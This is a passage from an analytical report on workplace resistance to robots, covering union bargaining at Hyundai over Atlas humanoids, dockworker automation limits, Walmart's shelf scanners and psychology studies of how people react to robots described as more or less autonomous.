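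In a survey of more than 20,000 European establishments, *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) found that those with employee representation were more likely to use robots. To check whether representation was the cause, the researchers used an Italian rule that lets workers set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees. They compared firms just above and just below that size, which should be similar in most other ways. In their preferred analysis, representation had no statistically significant effect on robot purchases, but it increased purchases of other advanced digital tools by six percentage points.

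*Do German works councils counter or foster the implementation of digital technologies?* is less encouraging for supporters of works councils. Using 2016 data, it found less digital technology in establishments that had them. But councils encouraged the technology in establishments where many people did physically demanding work, which fits the hospital porters' relief at not pushing carts. Neither study measured how workers treated the machines once they arrived, so a plant would still count as a success even if its workers resented the robots.

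### Other explanations

A labour shortage could produce some of the same effects as a say in the decision. An employer who can't find replacements has to look after its existing staff, and workers who can easily find another job have less to fear from a robot. The German results support this, since works councils increased retention only where labour was plentiful. Where it was scarce, plants without a council kept their workers just as well. So workers may need a formal voice most when jobs are hard to find. The promise of redeployment was easy to keep in the Norwegian and Scottish hospitals because healthcare was expanding. Porters in a shrinking hospital might not believe the same promise.

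Norway's generous unemployment benefits could also make robots less threatening. But those benefits can't explain the goodwill in Scotland, where workers depend on the British benefits system, or the difference between the Scottish and English hospitals. They may have mattered more at the Norwegian drinks plant, where many people lost their jobs.

Better planning is harder to rule out as a reason for the goodwill. The Scottish hospitals built tunnels and lifts for the robots and allowed only service staff into them, so most employees never had to step aside for a robot. But the Norwegian robots shared corridors with staff, and installation was difficult almost everywhere. Hospitals typically took two to three years to fix problems such as robots that couldn't communicate with the lifts, so the goodwill can't have come from a smooth start. Lloyd and Payne don't describe the English hospital's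 layout, and cramped corridors there could have contributed to both the hostility and the low use of the robots.

The choice of sites probably makes consultation look better than it is. Lloyd and Payne reached the Norwegian factories through the food workers' union and the British ones through company managers. They acknowledge that they should ideally have included unionised British plants and less organised Norwegian ones. Without those, the factory comparison can't separate the effect of having a union from that of being in Norway. The hospitals' logistics managers and unions also had to agree to take part, and those in a bitter dispute had less reason to agree.

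Many of the people with the most to complain about had also left before the researchers arrived. They included some older porters who had found the computers daunting and retired early or taken other jobs, and the agency workers whom the sandwich factory no longer needed.

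## Can organised workers change whether and how robots are deployed?

The Norwegian and Scottish hospital unions bargained mainly over what would happen to people once the robots arrived. In January 2026 the union at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, went further and told the company that no robot could enter its factories without union agreement. By the end of August its members had held their first full-day strike in ten years and approved a deal that covers robots but gives the union no power to refuse them.

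### The Hyundai dispute

Hyundai Motor Group owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas. In early January the group showed the production version at CES, a technology fair in Las Vegas, and said it would be able to build 30,000 robots a year in the United States by 2028. The first Atlas robots are to go to the Metaplant, an electric vehicle factory near Savannah, Georgia. According to heise's *Union mobilizes against the use of humanoid robots at Hyundai*, the robots are to sort parts from 2028, do assembly work from 2030, and eventually work at every site in the group. Hyundai has not announced a date for its Korean factories.

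The union responded on 22 January with an internal letter warning that "not a single robot using new technology" could enter the workplace without an agreement (ARY News, *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan*, 2026). The union argued that staffing one position around the clock takes three workers, who cost about 300 million won a year in total, whereas a robot costs only its upkeep after purchase (Kim Ji-woong, *현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동*, "Hyundai union puts the brakes on Atlas", 2026). The Korea Times (2026) puts that upkeep at up to 14 million won a year, or about $9,500. The union's comparison leaves out the purchase price and assumes that one Atlas can do the work of three people, which nobody had shown on a Hyundai line. Hyundai replied that the robots would mainly do repetitive and dangerous tasks that people avoid.

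The annual wage talks began on 6 May. According to Lee Min-hyung (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, the union's demands included "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" and a bonus worth 30 per cent of the previous year's net profit, which would have cost more than 3 trillion won. On 24 June members voted to authorise a strike, with support of more than 86 per cent according to Lee and 92 per cent according to Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*. Both figures could be right if Lee's is a share of all members and Stan's is a share of those who voted, which would imply a turnout of about 94 per cent.

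From 13 July, workers on both shifts left two hours early on some days and four on others. On 21 August they struck for the full eight hours. Each striking worker lost 60 hours, and because the factories run two shifts, the lines stopped for about 120 hours. The two sides reached a tentative deal on 25 August. On 31 August, 19,183 of the 31,166 members who voted supported it (Choi Soo-sang, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*). That is 48 per cent of all members, so the deal passed without much enthusiasm.

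The union had 39,638 members at the time of that vote. *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026), a Yonhap story in The Korea Times, calls it a "400,000-member union", a figure that is almost certainly ten times too high.

The Georgia plan has since gone ahead. Choi Ran (2026), in *로봇 3만대 시대 준비* ("Preparing for the era of 30,000 robots"), reports that in September Hyundai opened a centre inside the Metaplant where Atlas robots practise sorting parts and moving materials. Hyundai plans to replace it in 2027 with one about ten times the size. Atlas is still due to start work on the production floor in 2028, as planned in January, and Kia, Hyundai's sister company, intends to follow at its own Georgia factory in late 2029. In November the Korean news site Newsway reported that the chipmaker GlobalFoundries would test Atlas from 2027.

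### What the union asked for and what it got

The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage Agreement After 111 Days* (2026) has the fullest account of the terms in English.

| Subject | Union's demand | Reported term |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | None without union agreement | Hyundai shares information about new technology, and both sides "jointly respond" to change |
| Jobs | Guaranteed employment and conditions related to AI | 500 new technical workers, 200 of them in late 2027 and 300 in 2028 |
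| Pay if hours fall | A fixed monthly wage that includes overtime | Discussion in the medium to long term |
| Base pay | 149,600 won more a month | 100,000 won more a month |
| Performance bonus | 30 per cent of last year's net profit | Four months' base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
| Retirement age | Later than 60 | 65, if the law changes |
| Members dismissed earlier | Reinstatement | Refused |

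None of these terms gives the union a veto. The preliminary wage deal commits Hyundai and the union to discuss employment when the company rolls out new businesses, according to Reuters journalists who saw the agreement (AsiaOne, *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes*, 2026). Hyundai can present its plan, listen to the union's objections and proceed anyway, which a German employer with a works council can't do with a device that monitors staff. The commitment might also not cover robots on existing assembly lines, since Hyundai could argue that a humanoid there is just new equipment, not a new business.

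The 500 jobs also fall well short of expected retirements. More than 2,000 production workers retire from Hyundai every year, according to Kwon and Hwang (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용* ("500 production hires despite plans for a robot factory"). If that continues, over 4,000 will leave in two years and the new recruits will replace about one in eight of them. Kwon and Hwang read the deal as a trade in which the company got automation and the union got employment, but the workforce can still shrink by thousands without dismissals. Minimum staffing levels, which the Norwegian drinks union had obtained, would have addressed this directly. The World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers' union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) is hostile to the deal, but its figure of nearly 10,000 Hyundai jobs lost over the past decade suggests how far a workforce can shrink through retirement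 and similar means.

The union did make some gains that could help it later. Hyundai dropped ten damages claims worth 21.17 billion won over earlier union action, which makes the next strike less risky. If the company keeps its promise to share information, the union will also know more about Atlas before it arrives. The two sides will negotiate again in 2027, a year before the robots start work in Georgia. Darth Sahara notes on the Russian technology site iXBT that, under a Korean labour law that took effect in 2026, unions can bargain collectively over company decisions that substantially change working conditions. Hyundai may therefore find it harder to insist that robots are a matter for management alone.

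The 15 shares give workers a small financial reason to support the robots. The union had pointed out in January that Hyundai's share price had soared because investors now valued it as a robotics company.

### How much of the strike was about robots?

Headlines in July and August described a strike against humanoid robots at Hyundai. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted by Ars Technica, called it "the car industry's first factory stoppage addressing humanoid robots". Hyundai denied this, saying that the union's demands were about pay, bonuses and retirement and that the use of robots in Korean factories was not under discussion (Ars Technica, *Hyundai claims humanoid robot plan is not part of talks*, 2026).

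The denial is hard to reconcile with the deal, which includes a passage on robotics that the two sides must have negotiated. Lee Min-hyung's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) names new technology as one of the key issues that held up an agreement. But the Korean newspaper Herald Economy (2026) lists the points in dispute as base pay, bonuses, the retirement age and reinstatement, and does not include robots. The Chinese business site Huxiu ran a headline about workers who feared for their jobs, but the article identified pay as the core demand.

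Pay probably mattered more than robots. The union had also struck in 2025, before Hyundai announced its plans for Atlas. Pay expectations were unusually high in 2026 because two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, had agreed to record bonuses. The union eventually accepted a deal that raised pay by more than the company's first offer but didn't include the consent rule. If robots had been the main cause, the union would probably have held out longer for that rule, or at least for a guarantee on staffing.

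One demand, however, belonged to both disputes. Hyundai pays its production workers a monthly salary, but overtime and night-shift allowances still depend on the hours they work. A robot that takes over the night shift could therefore cut a worker's income without taking away the job. The union wanted to fold these allowances into a fixed wage. Lee Min-hyung's *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test* (2026) quotes Kim Pil-soo, a professor of automotive technology, warning that the company would lose the flexibility it needs when demand for cars rises and falls. Hyundai agreed only to study the idea. Whether robots were central to the strike or hardly featured in it depends on whether this demand counts as protection against robots or as a pay demand. The June vote can't settle this, because members voted on the whole list at once.

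### What the strike cost

On 25 August *The Korea Times* published two figures for Hyundai's lost sales. The Yonhap story, citing industry sources, gave more than 2.3 trillion won and 55,200 vehicles, while Lee's article gave more than 1 trillion won.

The larger figure, 55,200 vehicles, equals 120 hours of Hyundai's output at the rate Huxiu gives, about 460 vehicles an hour. Dividing 2.3 trillion won by 55,200 gives a little under 42 million won per vehicle, or about $30,000, which is a plausible average price. *Hyundai Atlas strike puts humanoid deployment into labor talks*, on humanoid.guide, gives an early industry estimate of around 5,000 vehicles. The same method produces a similar number, 5,520, for the first three days of two-hour stoppages, which halted the lines for 12 hours.

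This method assumes that every vehicle the factories didn't build during the strike is a lost sale. Some customers will wait, and Hyundai plans to catch up in the second half of the year, so 2.3 trillion won is better read as the value of interrupted production. Lee doesn't explain the lower figure, which may be an older count or may allow for cars that Hyundai expects to build later. "More than 1 trillion" is also compatible with 2.3 trillion. Both figures are for revenue, and the lost profit would be much smaller because Hyundai doesn't pay for the parts of a car it hasn't built.

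Even the lower figure shows that the union could impose a serious cost on the company. It spent most of that leverage on money.

### A contract that does restrict automation

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have much stronger terms. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days in October 2024, then agreed a six-year master contract with the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance. Members ratified it in February 2025. The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment until it expires in September 2030. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment, but must go through a joint procedure on staffing and job protection. According to press accounts, they must also add a worker for each additional semi-automated yard crane.

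The union kept a ban on full automation that was already in the previous contract. The contract defines fully automated equipment as equipment without human interaction, so an employer could argue that the ban does not cover a machine with a remote operator standing by.

The dockworkers' position differs from that of Hyundai's workers mainly because their contract covers ports from Maine to Texas. A shipping company that dislikes the terms at one port will find the same terms at the next. Sending the cargo through the Pacific coast would still mean using a unionised port, and would add a long overland journey. The Hyundai union can stop every line in Ulsan, the city with the company's largest complex, but it doesn't represent anybody in Georgia.

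The dockworkers had also negotiated over container cranes and other port machinery for many years and could name the exact machines they meant, while Hyundai's workers were bargaining over a robot that had not yet been put to work in a Korean factory.

### Robots that came or went anyway

A union does not always keep robots out. Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026) describes Factory Zero, a General Motors plant in Detroit where the United Auto Workers represents the staff. The company installed about 50 robot arms there while 1,300 workers were still out of work after a layoff that was supposed to be temporary. Union leaders objected, but the arms were already in place. The arms are fixed machines. Weak sales of electric vehicles may explain the layoff better than the robots do, but the timing probably made it harder to persuade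 the remaining workers that robots would only do jobs nobody wanted.

Companies can also withdraw robots without organised opposition. In January 2020 Walmart was expanding its fleet of shelf-scanning robots, whose alerts annoyed some of its staff. That November, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Walmart had ended its contract with the maker, Bossa Nova Robotics, when the robots were in about 500 stores. Walmart had found simpler ways to get similar results. More customers were ordering online during the pandemic, so more employees were walking the aisles to collect groceries and could report empty shelves as they went. The head of Walmart's US business was also reportedly concerned about how shoppers would react to the robots.

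Walmart's American shop workers have no union, and there is no sign that their complaints about the scanning robots affected the decision to drop them. Walmart dropped the robots because people could do the same job alongside other work. Anyone who credits workers' resistance for a robot's removal should first check whether the robot was worth its cost.

### Delay, relocation, compensation, redesign and withdrawal

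A robot deployment can change in five ways after workers resist, or appear to resist, but the evidence that resistance caused the change is much stronger for some of these than for others.

| Outcome | Case | What happened | How far resistance explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | US East and Gulf coast ports | No full automation before late 2030 | Largely; the union made it a condition of the contract |
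| Relocation | Hyundai's Atlas | First use in Georgia, not Korea | Unknown; Hyundai had other reasons |
| Compensation | Hyundai; the Norwegian drinks plant | Money, hiring or income support | Largely, though at Hyundai pay was in dispute anyway |
| Redesign | Swedish hospital laboratory | The supplier adapted the robot with the analysts | Little; staff took part without a fight |
| Withdrawal | Walmart's scanners | The company ended the contract | Not at all, as far as anyone has reported |

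Unions seem to win compensation more easily than other outcomes. An employer can pay it without changing the robot or the timetable, and a union can show its members the result at once. Compensation suits people who worry mainly about income, but it does little for someone like the porter in the Danish basement, who would earn more but still get stuck behind the robot.

Workers usually need specific knowledge of a robot to get it redesigned, which may be why the best examples come from small groups who worked with one every day. A union negotiating for 40,000 people is badly placed to discuss where a robot should wait for the lift, but it can insist that someone consult the workers who use the lift.

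The withdrawal of a machine is the hardest outcome to attribute to workers. Individual workers who didn't cooperate probably helped end both the head-camera trials near Delhi and the Moxi trials around Seattle, without needing a formal veto. But the cameras overheated and the robot got lost, so the trials might have continued despite the same reluctance if the machines had worked better.

The reported terms may understate what the union achieved, because a company can also delay robots without saying so. Hyundai never announced a date for Atlas in Ulsan, so if it privately postpones the robot from 2029 to 2032 because it expects another strike, nobody outside the company will know.

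### Does a strong union send robots elsewhere?

Hyundai's plan for robots looks like an attempt to avoid union resistance. The Metaplant opened without a union, and Kia's Georgia factory is next to get them. Hyundai has published no date for robots in Korea, where its union is one of the most combative in the industry. The union also complained that two Korean plants were already short of work because car production had moved to the Metaplant, and pointed out that Hyundai intended to raise the Metaplant's capacity from under 100,000 vehicles a year to more than 500,000 by 2028.

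Hyundai chose Georgia before the union made its January demand, so the demand can't have caused the choice. The company might have expected trouble in Ulsan after decades of strikes, but it also had other reasons to begin in Georgia. The factory is new, Boston Dynamics is an American company, the robots will be built in the United States, and cars made there avoid the tariff on imports from Korea. A company with no union could easily have made the same decision.

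The same union has also accepted labour-saving technology at home. asiae.co.kr's *Hyundai Motor Company Reaches Uncontested Labor-Management Agreement* describes a 2023 deal to introduce "hypercasting" from 2026. Hypercasting is Hyundai's name for casting large sections of a car's body in one piece, instead of having workers and robots join many smaller parts. Members approved the deal with 58.8 per cent in favour, without a strike. Similarly, in the United States, General Motors put its robot arms in Factory Zero, a plant with a union.

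Larger studies don't suggest that firms generally avoid putting robots where workers are organised either. Belloc and colleagues found no sign that employee representation kept robots out. But they compared establishments, most of which belong to firms with nowhere else to put a robot. A multinational with similar factories in several countries has more choice, and averages across thousands of firms could hide what it does.

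Hyundai's decisions over the next few years will provide a better test. If Atlas works well in Georgia and Hyundai then sends it to other factories with weak unions or none, including some with older buildings and cheaper labour than Ulsan, avoiding union resistance will become the most likely explanation for where it deploys robots. If Ulsan gets its robots soon after Georgia, Hyundai probably started in the US for practical reasons. Either way, moving production can hurt workers who never see the robot. If a Korean plant loses a model to Georgia, it loses the jobs of the people who built that model, even if an agreement protects every remaining job on its lines.

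This gives unions a reason to organise across sites, as the dockworkers have. A consent rule that applied only in Korea could protect existing production lines but make new investment there less likely.

### Should employers overcome resistance or heed it?

Employers' representatives mostly treat the resistance at Hyundai as a threat to competitiveness. The company's operating profit fell by 30.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 after the United States imposed tariffs, and competition from Chinese carmakers is growing. In Lee's article on the wage reform, Hwang Yong-yeon of the Korea Enterprises Federation argued that the main question was how both sides could raise productivity once AI and robots were in the factory. Yoo Il-ho of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry worried that smaller manufacturers would face the same demands as Hyundai with less money to meet them.

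These points are serious because a carmaker that falls far enough behind its rivals can't protect anyone's job. The Norwegian drinks union cooperated with automation for much the same reason. But the argument is a weaker reason to ignore objections, because overriding them can also be expensive, as the English hospital with the underused robots found.

The union resists to protect its members, who will bear the loss if the company's assurances turn out to be wrong, and a strike is more effective before the robots arrive than after. But this protection can leave out others, such as the temporary workers at the British sandwich factory. At Hyundai, much of the money went to people who already had secure, well-paid jobs, while the young people who might have replaced 4,000 retirees will compete for 500 posts.

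Some researchers see a third use for resistance, which is to show what is wrong with a plan. The Danish porters had noticed a real problem with the robots' route, and the nurses who wouldn't give Moxi blood samples understood the consequences of a late delivery.

The Hyundai workers could not report faults of that kind because they had not worked with Atlas, but they could still find a fault in the company's plan. Hyundai defended the robots as a way to take over tasks that people avoid, yet it plans to move them on to assembly, the ordinary work of a car factory, in 2030. That mismatch made the union's demand for guarantees reasonable, whether or not the union should have a veto.

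To find out which kind of objection is behind a strike or boycott, a manager could ask whether workers would still object if everyone's job and income were safe. The porters would still have been stuck behind the robot, so it needed a different route. The Hyundai union's case would be much weaker, which suggests that the disagreement was largely about who bears the risk, and bargaining is a better way to settle that than redesigning the robot. The answer won't always be clear, and workers have some reason to present a dispute over money as one about safety, while managers have some reason to blame workers' fear for problems caused by a badly planned robot.

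In *The Future Is Rosie?* (2025), roboticist Laurel Riek and Lilly Irani, who studies technology and labour, criticise arguments that present automation as inevitable, which they consider disempowering. If robots are coming whatever anyone does, workers can only adapt, and managers only have to explain the change. Riek and Irani want people to challenge that premise, because organisations decide what to automate and could decide otherwise.

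Hyundai says that in its deal with the union, both sides agreed that physical AI and robotics were essential to the company's "future competitiveness and survival". A union that has accepted this will find it awkward to oppose a particular robot in 2027, although Hyundai didn't specify in its statement which robots are essential, how many, or in which jobs.

A good reply to Riek and Irani is that competition limits what a single company can refuse. A carmaker, for example, may have little choice about automating more over the next twenty years. But that claim is about an industry over decades, and people often use it to defend a specific purchase this year. Walmart planned to put scanners in a thousand stores, then dropped them within months after noticing that its employees were already walking past the shelves.

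## Do people object more to robots that act on their own?

The Hyundai union objected to Atlas before its members had worked with the robot, and it bargained mostly over pay and jobs. Those concerns would apply to any machine that could work around the clock, autonomous or not. Psychologists have studied whether autonomy itself bothers people, usually by describing a robot as more or less autonomous and asking people how they feel about it.

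### Robots that can ignore an order

In *Can we control it?* (2017), Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck showed people in the United States a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The sample was 176 people recruited through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, according to the review *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023).

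People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots rated robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, safety and resources, which the researchers call realistic threats, and to human identity and distinctiveness. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. These differences were statistically significant, but they could still be small. Realistic threats often accounted for more of the change in attitudes than identity threats did.

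The experiment combined autonomy with disobedience. A hospital delivery robot that finds its own way around a trolley is autonomous, but it can't refuse to make a delivery. A robot that ignores commands would alarm most people even if it did little else on its own. To separate the effects of autonomy and disobedience, researchers would need another group who saw robots that act on their own but always obey.

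There doesn't seem to be a direct replication. Two later experiments varied autonomy without suggesting that the robot might disobey, and their results were much milder.

### The same robot described differently

In *Robocalypse?* (2021), Stapels and Eyssel asked 163 German students to read about VIVA, a planned home robot. In one description, VIVA waits for its owner to say its name and then plays music on request. In the other, it notices its owner nodding, says "Welcome home" and suggests music.

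Students who read about the more autonomous version of VIVA liked it more (5.18 against 4.76 on a seven-point scale) and did not trust it less. They also felt slightly more torn about it (4.27 against 3.96), but this difference was no longer significant once Stapels and Eyssel controlled for how readily each student took to technology.

This is weak evidence that autonomy makes robots likeable. One of the three items measuring liking was about VIVA's politeness, and a robot that welcomes people home is likely to score well on that whether or not it is autonomous. Students also barely noticed the difference between the two versions, rating VIVA's autonomy at 4.55 in one group and 4.18 in the other. Only 43 of the 163 wanted to live with VIVA, and autonomy made no difference to that. When students listed their worries, they mentioned privacy and data security 143 times and dangers such as the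 robot "becoming autonomous" only 22 times.

People may react differently when a robot is in the room. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues had 33 people visit a house where a Pepper robot asked them to do things such as show identification, feed a cat and dance. They told about half the visitors that Pepper was acting independently, and told the rest that a person was controlling it and showed them the control room. In fact, an operator controlled Pepper for both groups, so any difference came from what people believed.

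Believing that Pepper was autonomous made no clear difference to how people behaved. Of the 16 people who thought it was autonomous, 13 showed it their identification and seven danced. Of the 17 who knew it had a human operator, 12 showed their identification and eight danced. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. People who thought Pepper was autonomous rated it as more sincere (6.36 against 5.16), but this was the only one of four trust measures that differed significantly, so it may be a chance result. If the difference is real, it may be because a robot's friendly remarks seem less sincere when someone in the next room is choosing them.

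### Feeling less in control

Autonomy has a more consistent effect on people's sense of control than on their trust. Woźniak's *Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* summarises an experiment in which people played a game with four robot partners. One always did what the player wanted, one acted entirely on its own, and the other two sometimes used their own judgement. The more independently a robot acted, the less in control people felt. Trust depended on whether the robot used its independence to help or behaved unpredictably, so it did not simply fall along with control.

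People may even prefer to give up control of a minor task. Chanseau compared household tasks that a robot performed automatically or semi-automatically. People felt less in control when the robot carried biscuits automatically, but they preferred this. They did not want it to choose the date of a doctor's appointment, because that made them feel infantilised. By analogy, a nurse might be glad to let a delivery robot choose its route but object if it chose which patient she saw next.

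Autonomy can also affect how responsible people feel for the result. In another of Woźniak's studies, people remotely controlled a humanoid robot that gave them varying amounts of automatic help. The help made them more efficient, but the more the robot did by itself, the less responsible they felt for the outcome. That would matter if a robot delivered the wrong medicine and the nurse who sent it no longer felt responsible for checking.

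### Human looks and human minds

People often assume that a robot that looks human can also think and decide for itself, so an experiment on appearance can unintentionally test autonomy too. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate*, which covers six studies of AI collaborators, acknowledges that in some of them the more human descriptions also differed in emotion, agency, adaptability and expected performance. The researchers therefore say they can't isolate the effect of human likeness.

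*Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) came closer by varying what people believed about the minds of perfectly humanlike robots. Participants who believed such robots could be conscious expected to feel more comfortable in a shop or restaurant staffed by them. They also saw the robots as more of a threat to human distinctiveness (5.06 against 4.08), but not as a significantly greater threat to jobs or safety. The paper also states that these participants were more likely to choose a pro-robot organisation for a donation, but the difference (50 per cent against 40) was not statistically significant.

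So people can see a robot as a threat to what makes humans special without feeling less comfortable around it. But these participants were imagining themselves as customers. A waiter in the same restaurant might care more about losing shifts to the robot than about whether it was conscious.

### Robots in charge

A robot's position at work may matter more than its appearance. *When your boss is a robot* (Yam, Goh and colleagues, 2022) found that workers given negative feedback by robot supervisors were more spiteful towards those that seemed more human. People often resent negative feedback from a human boss too.

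Human likeness had the opposite effect when robots served people. People liked the more humanlike robots more and were more forgiving of their mistakes, Yam explains in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). Yam concludes that people see robots as threats when the robots can criticise or replace them, and as friends when the robots serve them. A friendly face on a hospital robot may therefore help when the robot delivers supplies, but make things worse if the robot tells nurses they are too slow.

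This research doesn't show that autonomy causes spite. A humanlike supervisor may seem to have formed its own opinion of someone's work, and workers might resent that more than its appearance. Comparing it with a machine-like supervisor that also judged their work for itself would help to separate the two explanations.

Robot authority can affect work even when nobody retaliates. SWPS University in Poland describes an experiment in which either a Pepper robot or a person supervised participants' work. People worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. They were also less obedient, with rates of 63 per cent for the robot and 75 per cent for the person, according to ScienceBlog. Some may have been resisting, while others may have seen little point in impressing a machine. The experiment compared a robot with a person, so it can't show whether people would have worked harder for a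 less autonomous robot.

In an MIT experiment reported by Human Resources Online, people were more satisfied when the robot had partial or full autonomy, which the researchers had not expected. People and robots both fetched Lego pieces, which only people could assemble, and the researchers varied how much control people had over their own role. As the researchers had expected, the teams were more efficient when robots were in charge.

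"Autonomy" here meant authority over how the team worked, which is different from a delivery robot finding its own way to a ward. People may be happy to let a robot organise a short game if it does so efficiently. The robot couldn't affect participants' pay or appraisals, and they didn't have to keep taking orders from it after the game.

### What care workers would use

Surveys of workers can show which tasks they would give to robots. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 152 people with healthcare experience in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Everyone watched short videos of four robots: a delivery robot (the TUG), a robot that lifts patients into bed, one that measures vital signs such as blood pressure, and an exoskeleton, which is a powered frame that patients wear to help them walk.

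The table gives average scores out of 7. Intention means how far people planned or expected to use the robot within the next one or two years.

| Robot | Overall rating, US | Overall rating, Mexico and Chile | Intention, US | Intention, Mexico and Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers supplies | 5.84 | 6.21 | 4.85 | 3.67 |
| Lifts patients into bed | 5.46 | 6.10 | 4.35 | 3.74 |
| Measures vital signs | 5.73 | 6.09 | 4.52 | 3.78 |
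| Helps patients walk | 6.07 | 6.59 | 4.34 | 3.55 |

Londoño and colleagues conclude that people preferred robots for logistical and physically demanding work to robots for tasks involving close interaction with patients, but their results only roughly fit this pattern. Both groups rated the exoskeleton highest overall, even though a patient has to wear it. The lifting robot scored lower, despite doing some of the heaviest work in a hospital. The differences were also small, with the type of robot accounting for less than 2 per cent of the variation in each score the researchers tested.

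Participants' comments help explain the order. They often described the exoskeleton as giving patients more independence. They feared that the lifting robot might malfunction and drop someone, and that staff would forget how to take vital signs if a robot always did it. Some were also concerned about fully autonomous systems that nobody checked, but few mentioned job losses. The delivery robot was popular even though it drives itself around the hospital, so people seem to have been more concerned about what would happen to the patient if a robot made a mistake than about whether it moved by itself. One participant asked who would take the blame if a robot delivered the wrong drugs.

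Participants in Mexico and Chile rated every robot more favourably than the Americans did but were less likely to expect to use it. Their favourable ratings may still have been sincere, because two of the three questions about intention asked what they planned or predicted over the next 24 months, which depends on whether their employer will buy a robot. A nurse might like an exoskeleton but expect not to use one because her clinic can't afford it. Participants in Mexico and Chile often mentioned cost and unequal access to technology, which Londoño and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for the gap.

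The Americans' answers show a similar gap. They gave the exoskeleton its highest overall rating but, by a very small margin, its lowest score for intention to use it. Many healthcare workers have no patients who are learning to walk again, whereas almost every ward needs supplies. A manager who chooses a robot by its overall rating could buy one that staff rate highly but have little use for.

The study reports Mexico and Chile as one group, so it can't show whether the gap was equally large in both. Participants had also only watched videos of the robots, not worked with them.

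### Are Japanese people more accepting?

Zeng and colleagues' survey of attitudes to a street-cleaning robot does not support the common belief that the Japanese accept robots more readily than Europeans do. German respondents were slightly more willing than Japanese respondents to have such robots in their city, by 0.30 points out of 7, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers compared the two countries on 21 measures without correcting for the number of tests, so it is weak evidence that Germans are more accepting of robots.

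The differences in fear and perceived threat were clearer. Japanese respondents reported more fear of the robot (2.77 against 2.21) and more emotional threat (3.19 against 2.38). They also had slightly less experience with robots, which doesn't fit the popular image of Japan. But on most questions, favourable or unfavourable, their average answers were closer to the middle of the scale. They may have been more reluctant to choose extreme answers, which would make them look both less enthusiastic and more fearful than they were.

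The survey covered the general public, so it can't show how a Japanese street cleaner would react if the robot took over part of the job. Better evidence about workers comes from Sakura, where care workers rejected a lifting robot almost at once.

Turja and Oksanen's *Robot acceptance at work* (2019) analyzed 27 European Union countries and linked acceptance of robots at work to personal experience with robots and to how technologically oriented a country was. Experience may make people more accepting, but people who already like robots may also be more likely to seek them out. A survey that measures experience and acceptance at the same time can't separate these explanations.

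### A robot that needs less help

More autonomy might also make a robot easier to work with. The kitchen staff in the Danish basement complained that their robots couldn't do enough on their own. A robot that could get around a box, or at least report what was wrong, would have spared them much of the work of looking after it. The experiments on descriptions of autonomy couldn't detect this benefit, because participants never had to help a robot that was stuck.

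One caregiver in Londoño and colleagues' survey said that someone would still have to watch the lifting robot throughout the lift, and because the robot was slow, this could take up staff time on a busy ward. A robot that could safely lift a patient unsupervised would solve that problem. But other participants were afraid of the robot dropping someone, and they would probably want more supervision. Autonomy is easier to accept in a robot that handles linen, because dropping a sheet wouldn't hurt anyone.

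Repeated contact could also reduce people's unease. In *I Can See it in Your Eyes* (2021), people interacted with a robot in three sessions, and both their discomfort and their average rating of how threatening it seemed fell, the latter from 1.87 to 1.67. This was a small change from an already low level, and three sessions are very different from four years around robots in a basement. As with the hospital delivery robots, experience will probably win staff over only if a more autonomous robot needs less help.

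A proper test of this question requires workers to do something close to their real job. Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues (2025) came close in that respect in *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments*. They randomly assigned 115 healthcare workers to teams that had 15 minutes to treat a critically ill child, simulated by a robotic mannequin, while an actor playing a relative interrupted them. Some teams had an ordinary crash cart, which holds emergency supplies, and others had one that guided them to the right drawer with speech or flashing lights.

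Staff reported less effort with the talking cart. Frustration was slightly, but not significantly, higher with the robotic carts than with the ordinary one. Fewer than half the participants completed the workload questionnaire, because they had only ten minutes between scenarios.

The result suggests that a robot can make urgent work easier if it gives the right help at the right time. It doesn't show that an autonomous robot would, because trained physician assistants were secretly operating the cart. They listened to what the team needed, looked up the right drawer and pressed a button to make the cart speak. An autonomous cart would have to understand the request by itself, over the noise of the alarms and a shouting relative.

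## What do the findings predict for more autonomous robots at work?

Robot makers are trying to build robots that work without hidden operators like those who controlled the talking crash cart. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest attempt, a model that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into movements of a robot's arms and hands.

### What humanoids can do in late 2026

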